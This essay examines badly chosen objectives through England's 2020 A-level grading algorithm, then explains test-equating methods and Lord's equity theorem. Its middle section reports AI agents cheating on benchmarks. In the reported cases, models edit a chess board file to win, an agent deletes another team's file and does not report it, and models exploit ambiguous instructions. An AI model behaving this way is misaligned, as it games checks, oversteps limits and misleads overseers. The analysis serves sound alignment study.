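# AI systems that correctly optimize a badly chosen objective, examined through exam grading and test equating

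## How a badly chosen objective differs from a misbehaving system

In 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. In Williamson's *Letter from Secretary of State for Education to Sally Collier* (2020), the education secretary told the exam regulator, Ofqual, to award grades anyway and to keep their distribution on "a similar profile to that in previous years". Ofqual built a statistical model that produced grades with that profile, and on 13 August students received their A-level grades, which decide most university places. Four days later Ofqual withdrew them, and in Taylor's *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020) its chair promised every student the school's estimate or the model's grade, whichever was higher.

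The model worked as designed. In his *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee*, from September 2020, Taylor conceded that the approach had lost public confidence while "operating exactly as we had intended it to". This kind of failure can occur wherever people hand a decision to a formula, an institution or a machine. The system does what they set it to do, and they find that they do not want the result. In AI research, such failures are part of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to do what people actually want. They need a different remedy from a malfunction, because the system has no fault to repair, and under some conditions a stronger optimizer makes the outcome worse.

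### The terms

The terms "principal" and "agent" come from economics. LaCroix (2022), in *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial*, describes a principal as someone who appoints an agent to act on their behalf, as a car owner does with a mechanic. Trouble arises because the two want different things and the mechanic knows more about the car. LaCroix argues that the alignment of AI systems has the same structure. A badly chosen objective is an unusual case of this problem because the fault lies in the principal's instructions. The mechanic honestly replaces every part on the owner's list at a fair price, but the car still does not run because the list was wrong. Economists have shown that a principal who knows everything the agent knows could write a contract that controls the agent perfectly, but this does not help a principal who asks for the wrong thing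 in the contract.

Here, the *principal* is the person or body that a system acts for and that sets its objective. The *specified objective* is the target written into the system, such as a formula, a reward or a constraint, and the *intended goal* is what the principal wanted that target to bring about. *Faithful implementation* means that the system achieves the specified objective by permitted means, without error, exploit or disobedience. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. In one of LaCroix's examples, voters treat a party's platform as a proxy for what the party will do in office. Most specified objectives are proxies, because formulas require measurable inputs.

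In the 2020 case the specified objective was a distribution of grades close to that of earlier years, but the intended goal was wider. Williamson wanted results that would let students move on to further study or work. Taylor told MPs in the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020) that Ofqual also had legal duties to ensure that grades were valid, held standards steady from year to year and commanded public confidence. Matching earlier distributions was a proxy for much of this. There was also more than one principal, because the minister set the policy and Ofqual designed the algorithm. Ofqual was therefore both the minister's agent and the principal of its own model.

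### Four failures of another kind

A coding error is the easiest case to distinguish from a badly chosen objective. If a program reads a school's ranking in reverse order, it gives the top grades to the weakest students, and correcting the program fixes this. An exploit achieves a high score by means the principal had forbidden. For example, an AI agent told not to search the web looks up the answer online and submits it. Disobedience means abandoning the specified objective, as when an exam board that dislikes the regulator's formula issues the teachers' grades instead.

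The remaining failure arises only in systems that learn. Training a neural network means searching through possible settings of the network for ones that score well on some objective. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, pointed out that this search may find a network that itself pursues an objective, and that this learned objective need not match the one used in training. In their toy example, the designers reward an agent in a maze with 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training happens to be red. A second rule, 1 for reaching something red and 0 otherwise, would have produced the same rewards, so nothing in training distinguishes the two. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may walk reliably to the red objects.

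Hubinger and colleagues call the gap between the training objective and the learned one the *inner* alignment problem. A badly chosen objective belongs to the *outer* alignment problem, which is the gap between the training objective and what the programmers intended. A small change to the maze example shows this. Suppose the designers wanted the agent to leave the building but rewarded it for reaching doors, forgetting that some doors open onto cupboards. An agent that has learned this reward perfectly will end up in a cupboard, and more training on the same reward will get it there faster.

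Both gaps can occur together, and they can be hard to tell apart from outside. Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is running a search of its own depends on its internal structure and can't be settled by observing its behaviour. This doubt doesn't arise with a fixed statistical formula, because it has no learned objective that could differ from the written one.

### What misbehaviour looks like

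Outside testers now routinely measure misbehaviour by AI systems. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models, and each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent assigned to free space in a shared store of build files deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting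 it.

The confidence intervals are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, whose score is also 4.1%), but they cannot account for a spread from under 1% to over 60%. Every model faced the same tasks, so most of that spread must come from differences between the models. With a badly chosen objective, by contrast, replacing one faithful system with another produces the same bad result. Taylor made roughly this argument about 2020. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had also adopted similar models and withdrawn them, and he doubted that a better algorithm would have made the outcome much more acceptable. This is the right sort of evidence to look for, but it is weaker than it seems because the four models resembled one another, and because Taylor chaired Ofqual, which had designed the English model, so he had reason to look for the fault elsewhere.

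### A test in three parts

A failure is due to a badly chosen objective when three conditions hold: the system achieved the specified objective, it used only permitted means, and its principal would, on reflection, reject the result. Coding errors, inner misalignment and disobedience normally fail the first condition, and a forbidden exploit fails the second. If the first two conditions hold and the principal is happy to keep the result, the system has worked as intended.

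The 2020 grades pass the first question if we allow some leeway. According to Ofqual's interim report, *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), A-level results at grade A and above rose by 2.4% on 2019. That was more than the change in a typical year but far less than the schools' own estimates would have produced, and Williamson had asked for a similar distribution only "as far as is possible". The means were permitted, since Williamson had ordered standardization across schools and left the method to Ofqual.

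The third answer is less clear than the speed of the withdrawal suggests. Williamson's *2020 Statement on GCSE and A-Level Results* rejected the result. In it, the minister who had given the direction said the process had produced more "inconsistency and unfairness" than appeals could resolve. Taylor, however, still thought standardization was sound in principle and fairer than leaving the teachers' grades alone. He told MPs that the mistake was to believe the public would ever accept it. But public confidence was among Ofqual's legal duties from the start, so a grading system that the public would not accept missed part of its intended goal, whatever its designers thought of its statistics. For that reason, I think the record doesn't support reading this as a regulator giving way to pressure without changing its mind about the objective.

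### The loophole nobody had forbidden

*You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment by Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems. The researchers told language models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, never won a normal game. In 88% of its runs it hacked the environment instead, for instance by editing the file that stored the position of the pieces. An earlier model, o1-preview, attempted similar hacks in 36% of 123 runs. Ward concludes that nothing malfunctioned and that the models pursued the objective they had.

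Whether editing the file was a faithful implementation depends on what "win" means. It achieved the objective if "win" means that the file shows a won position, but not if it means winning by the rules of chess. Nobody had ruled out editing the file, but hardly anyone who asks for a chess victory would accept one obtained this way.

People disagree about such cases partly because they define cheating differently. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counts an action as cheating if it is out of scope for the task or explicitly disallowed by the rules. AISI's own tests have a written scope, which makes this definition fairly easy to apply. A bare instruction to win at chess has no written scope, so someone has to judge what it covered. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks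 "while violating its intent". By that standard the chess models plainly misbehaved. But intent alone is too broad a test. The 2020 grades also satisfied the check, by producing a familiar distribution, and defeated the purpose behind it, yet nobody would say that Ofqual's formula had hacked anything. Distinguishing a bad objective from a bad system also requires asking how the system met its objective.

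Whether a system is misbehaving may also depend on what it could have worked out. *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), drawing on earlier work, lists what an agent must do to exploit a loophole: represent its own goals, infer the other party's, see that they conflict, and notice that the instruction is ambiguous. The experiments gave language models a goal, such as keeping as many rings as possible, and a duty to comply with the user. The models then received an ambiguous request whose obvious reading suited the user and whose less obvious reading suited the model's goal. Models selectively chose the reading that served their goal. Many people would blame a person who did this to a colleague, even if it broke no rule, and they judge the models the same way. Others look mainly at the instruction and think its author should have removed the ambiguity.

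A sensible rule makes permission depend on the kind of system. A formula is permitted to do whatever its specification leaves open, because the specification is all it can follow. If a system can infer what its principal meant, silence on an obvious point is not permission. Editing the board file is then misbehaviour, though a careless instruction contributed to it. The drawback of this rule is that observers have to establish what the system could infer. AISI found that models described their own cheating as wrong less than half the time and often called it allowed, possibly because they misunderstood. Some loophole cases will therefore remain in dispute.

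Adding the missing rule and running the task again can help distinguish a badly chosen objective from a misbehaving system. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tried this with 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, using three increasingly strict sets of instructions. The strictest listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure. These clearer instructions cut the rate of cheating by roughly three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%. Cheating that continued despite an explicit ban is misbehaviour by any definition. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more under a stricter prompt than without one.

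### Why exam grades

Exam grading adds a conflict between comparability and fairness to individuals that is less open in most software. *Comparability* means that a grade stands for the same thing across schools and *cohorts*, the groups of people who take a qualification in the same year. Universities and employers rely on it when they choose between applicants. *Fairness to individuals* means that each person's grade reflects what that person can do. In an ordinary year the exam serves both goals, but without an exam they can conflict.

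Taylor gave MPs the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would have a bad day and get a B. A grader who gives all 1,000 an A will be right for about 800 of them, but will award about 200 more As than the exam would have. A grader who has to match the exam's totals must choose 200 students to get a B. If nothing distinguishes the students, this second grader can expect to get only 680 grades right, 640 As and 40 Bs. The national totals match exactly, but fewer students get the right grade. Ofqual used teachers' rankings to make the choice. A good ranking recovers some of the loss, but teachers cannot predict who will have a bad day in the exam. Taylor said all 1,000 would quite reasonably regard themselves as A-grade students.

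The case is also useful because its records are public. The government published the minister's direction. Ofqual's interim report described the method and its accuracy when tested on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, the predictions were within one grade of the real result for more than 90% of students. This is a lenient measure, since it counts a B predicted for an A student as accurate. Within three weeks of results day, Ofqual's chair was explaining to a parliamentary committee what had gone wrong, so the principal's reflection, usually the hardest part of the test to observe, is also on record.

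England's 2020 grading case did not involve a powerful optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues contrast a system that searches for good outcomes with a bottle cap, which keeps water in only because a person searched for a shape that would. Ofqual's model was closer to the bottle cap. Ofqual's staff did the searching, trying 11 or 12 candidate models on past results before choosing one. The case is therefore good evidence about how people come to choose a bad objective, but much weaker evidence about what happens when a capable machine pursues one.

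## How test equating makes scores comparable

Suppose the average score on a 40-question test rises from 27 one year to 30 the next, and the two years had different questions (Kolen, 1988, *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*). The new questions may have been easier, the new cohort stronger, or both, and nobody can tell which from the scores alone. This problem arises in any testing programme that writes new questions for each sitting. Most large programmes do, because people who have already seen the questions would have an advantage.

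Psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities with tests, deals with this problem through *equating*, a statistical adjustment that lets people use scores on different versions, or *forms*, of a test interchangeably. Psychometricians build the forms to a single specification, with the same mix of topics and question types, and equating corrects for any remaining differences in difficulty.

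Two simpler alternatives to equating are each unfair to some candidates. A programme can report raw scores, which favours whoever sat the easier form, or it can rescale each sitting to the same average, say 50. Rescaling removes the difference in difficulty, but also any difference between the cohorts. Kolen imagines a test held in February and August, with stronger candidates in August. The same performance earns a higher score in February, so a candidate who knows this has a reason to sit then. The rescaled average also stays at 50 however much candidates improve, so it cannot show a trend.

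Equating instead carries one scale forward from form to form. In another of Kolen's examples, a raw score of 28 on the first form earns a reported score of 14. If the second form is one point easier, a test taker needs a 29 to earn the same 14, and if the third is one point easier than the second, a 30. Errors accumulate along this chain. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, describes how the SAT, an American college admissions test, tied each new form to four old ones between 1994 and 2016, partly so that a single bad link would do less damage. Dorans, Moses and Eignor (2010) point out in *Principles and Practices of Test Score Equating* that one error in the conversion can affect the score of everyone who took the test.

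### Separating the test from the cohort

The most direct way to compare two forms is to give both to the same people. If a large, representative group averages 72 out of 100 on Form 1 and 77 on Form 2, ability can't explain the gap, so Form 2 is about five points easier. The order of the forms can distort this result, because people get tired, which makes whichever form they take second look harder, or get used to the test, which makes it look easier. Testers therefore give half the group Form 1 first and the other half Form 2 first. The main drawback is that everyone has to sit two tests.

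With randomly equivalent groups, each person takes only one form of the test. Testers hand out the two forms alternately in each room, which gives two groups of nearly equal ability. They again treat the difference in average scores as a difference in difficulty. This design needs more people because the two groups will differ a little by chance. It also exposes two forms on the same day, which is a concern for programmes that want to keep their questions secret. The ACT, the SAT's main competitor, equates this way, as did the redesigned SAT of 2016.

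The third design suits programmes that can use only one form per sitting. Different cohorts take different forms, but the forms share a set of questions, called the *anchor*. A difference in the cohorts' results on the anchor is evidence that the cohorts themselves differ. The SAT first used an anchor for equating in 1941. Anchor questions may count towards the candidate's score, or they may sit in a separate section that doesn't count. The programme has to disguise such a section, since candidates who recognize it may not try.

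An anchor also has to be a miniature version of the whole test. Kolen shows why with two groups that are equally good overall. Group A answers 70% of one type of question correctly and 80% of another, while Group B does the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of each type, both groups average 75%. But if three-quarters of the anchor questions are of the first type, Group A gets 72.5% of the anchor right and Group B gets 77.5%, so Group B wrongly looks stronger. A longer anchor makes it easier to cover the test properly. The usual rule of thumb is at least 20 questions, or 20% of the test.

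### Converting the scores

Once researchers know or have estimated how one population would score on both forms, they need a rule for converting scores on one form into scores on the other.

*Mean equating* shifts every score on one form by the difference between the two forms' averages. If the averages are 72 and 77, it subtracts five points from every score on the easier form. This assumes that the difference in difficulty is the same for weak and strong candidates.

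*Linear equating* drops that assumption by also using the standard deviation (SD), which measures how widely scores spread around their average. Levine (1955), in *Equating the Score Scales of Alternate Forms Administered to Samples of Different Ability*, called two parallel forms equated when a single group has the same mean and the same standard deviation on both. To achieve this, linear equating treats two scores as equivalent if they lie the same number of standard deviations from their respective means. A score of x on form X then corresponds to this score on form Y:

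y = mean(Y) + [SD(Y)/SD(X)] × (x − mean(X))

Suppose form X has a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and form Y has a mean of 64 and an SD of 8. A score of 70 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, so it corresponds to one standard deviation above the mean on Y, which is 64 + 8 = 72. Mean equating would have given 74. The formula converts 50 to 56, 80 to 80 and 90 to 88. Form X is therefore harder than Y for most candidates but slightly easier for the very best, and adding the same number of points to every score cannot account for both differences.

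*Equipercentile equating* matches the whole score distribution. It treats two scores as equivalent if the same share of the population falls below each. If F(x) is the proportion of the population scoring at or below x on form X, and G(y) is the corresponding proportion for form Y, then x converts to G⁻¹(F(x)), the Y score with the same percentile rank. Kolen illustrates this with two 40-question forms of the ACT mathematics test, which more than 3,000 people took in random groups. A score of 20 on the second form was just below the middle of the distribution. A score of about 17 had the same position on the first form, so 20 converts to about 17. The gap was smaller higher up the scale, where 25 converts to about 23.

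For the ACT forms, linear and equipercentile equating gave similar results in the middle of the score range and different ones at the extremes. The two methods agree everywhere if the score distributions have the same shape. Equipercentile equating needs larger samples because it depends on the details of the distribution, and some of those details are due to chance in a modest sample. Researchers usually smooth the curves first, which reduces random error but adds a little bias. They also have to treat whole-number scores as points on a continuous scale, since the exact equivalent of a 28 may be 27.6.

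### When the new cohort is stronger

In an anchor design, each group takes only one of the two forms, so researchers have to estimate how it would have done on the other. Kolen gives figures for two 100-question forms that share 20 questions. Last year's cohort averaged 72 on the old form and 13 on the shared questions. This year's cohort averaged 77 on the new form and 15 on the shared questions.

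This year's cohort did better on the anchor, the questions that both cohorts answered, so at least part of the five-point rise in the mean score reflects better candidates. Someone who ignores the anchor and treats the cohorts as equally able will conclude that the new form is five points easier. Under mean equating, a candidate who scored 77 this year then gets 72 on the old scale.

How much of the difference in average scores comes from the cohorts rather than the forms depends on a statistical assumption. The Tucker method, a standard choice, assumes that the straight line relating anchor scores to total scores is the same in both cohorts. In Kolen's example, this method puts the new cohort four points ahead on either form. That cohort averaged 77 on the new form and would have averaged 76 on the old one, so the new form is only one point easier, and a 77 becomes a 76. Ignoring the anchor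 would have made every equated score in the stronger cohort four points too low.

Kolen also describes a cruder way to use the anchor, warning that it is a considerable oversimplification. The new cohort got 10% more of the common questions right, so it might be expected to score 10 points higher on a test of 100 questions. It scored only five points higher, which suggests that the new form is five points *harder* and that a 77 should become an 82. The same test results can thus give a candidate 72, 76 or 82, depending on how one gets from the anchor to the total score.

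More careful methods also give different results, but the differences are smaller. One family, which includes the Tucker method, estimates how a single combined population would have done on both forms. Another converts scores from the new form to the anchor using this year's results, then from the anchor to the old form using last year's. According to Moses, studies have found that the first approach has less overall error when the cohorts are similar, and the second has less when they differ substantially. The methods give identical results if the anchor correlates perfectly with both forms, or if the cohorts have the same distribution of anchor scores.

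### What counts as equating

These formulas can convert any set of scores into any other. One could align two lists of random numbers, and the distributions would match, but a number from one list would predict nothing about the other. For this reason psychometricians reserve the word "equating" for conversions that meet certain requirements. Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, gave a list of five that later writers have largely kept:

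- The two forms measure the same construct, meaning the same knowledge or ability.
- They are equally reliable, so that luck plays no larger part in one than in the other.
- The conversion is symmetrical: converting a score from X to Y and back again returns the original score.
- The conversion is equitable, in that no test taker has reason to care which form they take.
- The conversion is population invariant, which means that it comes out the same whichever group of people the researchers use to estimate it.

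Moses adds that candidates must take the forms under the same conditions, including timing, instructions and medium (paper or computer), and that the forms' reliability should be high as well as equal.

The symmetry requirement rules out using ordinary statistical prediction to equate scores. In the linear example above, suppose that scores on X and Y have a correlation of 0.9. The best prediction for someone with 70 on X is then 71.2 on Y, slightly closer to the average than the equated score of 72, because part of any high score is usually luck. Predicting back from 71.2 on Y gives 68.1 on X, not 70. Candidates who performed equally well would get different results depending on which form they took and which way the programme converted the scores.

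Equity is the most demanding requirement, and forms that differ in difficulty and contain any measurement error can't meet it exactly. Moses treats all the requirements as aspirational, and some psychometricians have called them vague, unnecessary or impossible. Fisher (2001), in *Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, instead criticizes them as too loosely grounded. Dorans and Holland thought that two forms built to the same blueprint satisfy the first requirement by definition. Fisher objects that a shared blueprint doesn't prove that the questions measure one thing, and that researchers should test this by checking whether people's answers fit a model of a single underlying ability. He quotes Dorans and Holland's admission that when someone equates unsuitable tests, "there is rarely any indication in the data" of the mistake, and replies that fit tests would provide plenty of warnings.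 Both sides accept that a meaningless conversion can look normal, and that evidence that a conversion is meaningful has to come from something other than the match between the distributions.

Conversions that don't meet the requirements for equating belong to the broader category of *linking*. A concordance relates two different tests with similar uses, as the published tables for the SAT and ACT do. It matches distributions just as equating does, but the results depend on who is in the sample. One SAT–ACT table would have been different for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score. Moses cites a proposed rule that two tests should have a correlation of at least 0.866 before anyone publishes a concordance. At that level, knowing a person's score on one test halves the typical error in predicting the other. Vertical scaling, another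 kind of linking, puts tests for different school years on one scale so that teachers can follow a child's progress. Tests for ten-year-olds and twelve-year-olds differ in content and difficulty by design, so their scores are not interchangeable even on a shared scale.

England had no exam in 2020 to serve as a second form, so what Ofqual did with the schools' judgments could not have been equating in this sense.

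### Equating without an anchor

Sometimes cohorts differ and there is no anchor. The SweSAT, Sweden's admissions test for higher education, had no anchor before 2011, although the mix of people taking it changes with the job market. In a recession, more people take it, and their backgrounds are more varied. In such cases, researchers can use background variables, or *covariates*, instead of an anchor. Examples include age, type of school and results on another test.

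The basic calculation reweights last year's averages to match this year's mix of candidates. Suppose that half of last year's candidates came from academic schools and averaged 80, while the other half averaged 60, for an overall average of 70. This year 70% come from academic schools. If candidates from each group would have done as well on last year's form as their predecessors did, this year's cohort would have averaged 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 60 = 74 on it. If they actually averaged 77 on the new form, the new form is three points easier, although the raw averages differ by seven. The full method reweights the whole distribution of scores in the same way.

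The calculation relies on the assumption in the clause beginning with "if". Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential Generalized Kernel Equating*, state precisely that among people with the same covariates, scores on a given form must have the same distribution in both populations. Nobody can check this directly, because no one in the new cohort took the old form. The assumption also biases the calculation against improvements that the covariates don't capture. If better teaching had raised the scores of both types of pupil by three points this year, their backgrounds would be unchanged, and the calculation would attribute the whole improvement to an easier test.

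Researchers with many covariates often combine them into a *propensity score*, the estimated probability that a person with a given background took one form rather than the other. Wallin and Wiberg (2024), in *Propensity Score Methods for Local Test Score Equating*, tried this on the quantitative section of the SweSAT. They divided 14,644 people, who had all sat two consecutive forms, into two groups and compared conversions based on age, gender and verbal score with conversions based on a 24-question anchor. For people in the top third of anchor scores, the two kinds of conversion mostly agreed to within half a point. For everyone else, the conversions differed by more than half a point across much of the scale.

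This is not surprising, because the covariates revealed so little. The best of them, verbal score, had a correlation of about 0.5 with the quantitative score, compared with 0.81 for the anchor. Even after the researchers sorted people into 20 bands by propensity score, the groups were still noticeably unbalanced on gender in more than half of the bands. In simulations, where Wallin and Wiberg could compare each method with a known right answer, the covariate methods did about as well as the anchor over most of the range. The researchers still describe covariates as a "better than nothing" option that should supplement anchors rather than replace them. Moses similarly concludes that using background variables may well be better than treating the cohorts as equal, but that the differences these variables miss can still prevent scores from being interchangeable.

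Vařejková and colleagues studied what happens when a covariate itself comes from a test that changes every year. In their simulations, one cohort took a version of the covariate test that was 10 points easier, which made the cohort look better prepared than it was. When the covariate was closely related to the main test, correcting the covariate first changed the equated scores by an average of five to seven points and removed much of the bias. Increasing the sample size tenfold did not solve the problem, because the error was systematic.

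They then applied the method to the Czech school-leaving exam, which has no anchor questions. Pupils can choose whether to take English, and fewer from academic schools chose it after the essay moved from the national exam to the schools. Average English scores in the spring sitting were 71.4 out of 95 in 2017, 70.2 in 2018 and 77.4 in 2019. The covariates were the type of school, whether the pupil was retaking the exam, and the score in the compulsory native-language test. After equating, a score of 80 in 2019 was worth only about 72 on the 2017 scale. A pupil with the average 2019 score would have scored about 69 in 2017, below that year's average. If the method's assumption holds, the 2019 cohort was slightly weaker than the 2017 one despite averaging six points higher.

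In this case, correcting the native-language scores first made a difference of only about half a point, since that test had hardly changed. The correction assumed that the pupils sitting the compulsory native-language test each spring were equally able from year to year. The researchers justified this on the grounds that almost the whole cohort sits the test and neither the curriculum nor the student population had changed. The assumption is plausible over two years, but it means that the comparison between cohorts in English depends on a judgment that they had equal native-language ability.

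### The objective

All of these methods can be stated as solutions to one optimization problem. Pick a target population, T, which may be a real group or a weighted mixture of two cohorts. Then choose an increasing function, φ, that makes converted scores on form X follow the same distribution in T as scores on form Y. In symbols, for every score y:

P(φ(X) ≤ y) = P(Y ≤ y) in T

Equipercentile equating matches the whole score distribution, apart from small discrepancies because scores are whole numbers. Linear equating is restricted to a straight line and matches the mean and standard deviation. Mean equating shifts every score by the same amount and matches the mean. The data design determines how much of the information about the target population T is observed and how much is assumed. Because the equating function φ is increasing, candidates who took the same form stay in the same order.

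The specified objective is therefore to match two score distributions, and the intended goal is to produce scores that people can use interchangeably. Dorans and Holland give five requirements that must be met for the scores to be interchangeable. Matching the full distributions guarantees only one of them, symmetry, so a testing programme can achieve its specified objective exactly and still fail the other four.

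## Why matching distributions does not guarantee fairness to each test taker

Equity is the requirement that concerns individuals, and a matched distribution can fail it. The psychometrician Frederic Lord introduced it in his 1980 book *Applications of Item Response Theory to Practical Testing Problems*. It depends on a person's *true score*, the average they would get over many repetitions of the same test. The *observed* score from a single sitting usually differs from this average because of luck, such as a good guess or a bad night's sleep.

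Brennan (2010), in *First-order and Second-order Equity in Equating*, states Lord's requirement in terms of true scores. Take all the people who have the same true score. Their converted scores on form X must have the same distribution as their scores on form Y, and this must hold at every true score. In symbols, for every score y and every true score τ on form Y:

P(φ(X) ≤ y | τ) = P(Y ≤ y | τ)

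The vertical bar means "among people whose true score is τ". Without it, the equation is the matching condition that equating is designed to satisfy across the whole population. If equity holds at every true score, averaging over the population shows that the overall distributions match too. But matching does not imply equity, because one student's loss can offset another's gain.

### Lord's theorem

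Lord proved that scores containing measurement error cannot meet this requirement unless the two forms are strictly parallel, meaning their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Strictly parallel forms need no score conversion. Brennan reports that psychometricians therefore sometimes call equating under Lord's definition "either impossible or unnecessary".

Measurement error causes the difficulty. If tests had no error, each student would have one fixed score on each form, and two forms measuring the same ability would put students in the same order. Equipercentile equating would then give every student exactly the score they would have got on the other form. With error, each student has a range of possible scores, and a conversion can change the values of those scores but not the student's chance of getting each one.

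A two-question test shows the problem. Suppose a student has an 80% chance of answering each question on form X correctly. The chances of getting zero, one or two right are 4%, 32% and 64%. On a harder form Y, where the student has a 60% chance on each question, the chances are 16%, 48% and 36%. Whatever values the conversion assigns to the three possible scores, this student gets the highest value 64% of the time on X and 36% of the time on Y.

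Equating, as Moses explains, does not reduce the error that arises because a particular student finds particular questions unusually easy or hard.

### Two weaker kinds of equity

Since full equity is unattainable, psychometricians use two weaker standards. *First-order equity* requires students with the same true score to get the same average score whichever form they take. *Second-order equity* requires their scores to have the same variance on both forms, so that luck matters equally. The variance matters most when there is a pass mark, because noise lowers the chance of passing for students whose true scores are above the mark and raises it for those below.

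Linear equating can match the mean and standard deviation exactly and still fail both standards. Suppose that forms X and Y both have a mean of 50 and a true-score variance of 100, but X has a reliability of 0.5 and Y a reliability of 0.8. *Reliability* is the share of the variance in observed scores that comes from differences in true scores. The observed variance is therefore 100/0.5 = 200 on X and 100/0.8 = 125 on Y, and the standard deviations are 14.1 and 11.2. Linear equating converts a score of x on form X to:

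y = 50 + (11.2/14.1) × (x − 50) ≈ 50 + 0.79 × (x − 50)

The converted scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 11.2, just like the scores on Y.

A student whose true score is 70 on both forms can expect 70 on Y. On X she can also expect 70 before conversion, but the conversion multiplies her 20-point lead over the mean by 0.79, which lowers her expected score to 65.8. The standard deviation of her error is 5 points on Y and 10 points on X, and the conversion reduces the X figure to 7.9. If she needs 68 for a university place and errors are normally distributed, her chance of reaching it is about 66% through Y and 39% through X.

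| True score | Expected score through X | Expected score through Y | Chance of reaching 68 through X | Chance of reaching 68 through Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.0 | 50 | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 60 | 57.9 | 60 | 10% | 5% |
| 70 | 65.8 | 70 | 39% | 66% |
| 80 | 73.7 | 80 | 77% | 99% |

Form X lowers the chance of passing for students who deserve to pass and raises it for some who don't. The chance is the same on both forms at a true score of about 63. If true scores are also normally distributed, 5.4% of all students reach 68 on either form, so someone who checked only the totals would find nothing wrong. The conversion is also calculated correctly. Scores on X are more spread out because luck affects them more, and the conversion can only remove the extra spread by shrinking real differences in ability too.

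### When linear equating is equitable

Brennan works out what would have prevented this. The slope of the linear conversion is the ratio of the two observed standard deviations, which he rewrites as:

slope = [true-score SD(Y) / true-score SD(X)] × √[reliability(X) / reliability(Y)]

In the example, the first factor is 1 and the second is √(0.5/0.8), or 0.79. If the reliabilities are equal, the second factor is also 1 and linear equating satisfies first-order equity.

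Equal reliabilities are enough for second-order equity if each form's error variance is the same at every true score. Otherwise, the ratio of the two forms' error variances must be the same at every true score and equal the ratio of their observed variances. Brennan considers constant error variance particularly unlikely in practice. A student who gets nearly every question right, for instance, has little room to score higher.

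A programme could instead convert scores with the formula that relates true scores on the two forms, applying it to observed scores because the true ones are unknown. In the linear case, this always satisfies first-order equity. In the example, it leaves scores on X unchanged, so the student with a true score of 70 can again expect 70. But her error on X still has twice the standard deviation of her error on Y, so her chance of reaching 68 is 58% through X and 66% through Y. The distributions also no longer match, since about 10% of all students now reach 68 through X, compared with 5.4% through Y.

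These results apply only to straight-line conversions, and Brennan thinks the true relationship between two forms is almost always curved. With a curved conversion, good and bad luck no longer cancel out. Suppose the right conversion is x²/100, and a student with a true score of 60 is equally likely to get 50 or 70. The converted scores are 25 and 49, which average 37, but the true score converts to 36. This gap shrinks as the error shrinks, so high reliability matters as well as equal reliability.

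The gaps are often small on well-made tests. Brennan calculated them for a pair of hypothetical forms with similar reliabilities, using a standard model of test scores. With 20 questions on each form and reliabilities of about 0.75, a student's average score differed between the two forms by 0.37 percentage points on average. With 60 questions and reliabilities of about 0.9, the difference fell to 0.14 points. Lord and Wingersky (1984) found in *Comparison of IRT True-Score and Equipercentile Observed-Score "Equatings"* that equating true scores and equating observed scores gave almost indistinguishable results on real data. This suggests that the choice between the methods matters little, but both could still be slightly inequitable. The large losses in the worked example come from a wide gap in reliability, which a programme can measure and usually avoid by making the less reliable form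 longer.

It could also close the gap by making the better form worse. Brennan recalls an old argument that adding random noise to the scores on the more reliable form makes the two forms equally reliable. If the programme in the example did this to Y, the forms would be interchangeable and equity would be perfect, with the student having a 58% chance of reaching 68 on either. But she would have lost part of her advantage on Y, and her chance on X would be no better than if X's scores had been left unconverted. Brennan calls the strategy "obviously inappropriate". He also remarks that if these two kinds of equity were the only criterion for choosing a method, the best equating would be no equating. Equity is an important requirement, but like matching distributions, it would make a poor sole objective.

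### A different conversion for each ability level

Almost four decades after Lord published his theorem, van der Linden (2019), in *Lord’s Equity Theorem Revisited*, found an incorrect statistical assumption in the proof. He showed that the theorem still holds because it follows directly from the fact that test scores are discrete, which is also why the two-question test could not be equated. But he argued that an obvious relaxation of the problem reverses the result, so that any two forms that measure the same ability can be equated, even if they differ in reliability or length.

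His own method, *local equating*, gives up the idea that everyone who takes a form needs the same conversion. He had proposed it in 2000, in *A Test-Theoretic Approach to Observed-Score Equating*. Local equating applies equipercentile equating separately at each level of ability instead of once to the whole population. If F and G are the distributions of scores on X and Y among people with ability θ, then for those people x converts to:

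y = G⁻¹(F(x)), with F and G taken at ability θ

In the worked example, students with a true score of 70 have X scores with a standard deviation of 10 and Y scores with a standard deviation of 5, so their conversion is 70 + 0.5 × (x − 70). For students with a true score of 50, it is 50 + 0.5 × (x − 50). Each group now has exactly the same score distribution on either form, which is what Lord asked for. But if one student from each group scores 68 on X, the student with a true score of 70 gets a 69 and the student with a true score of 50 gets a 59.

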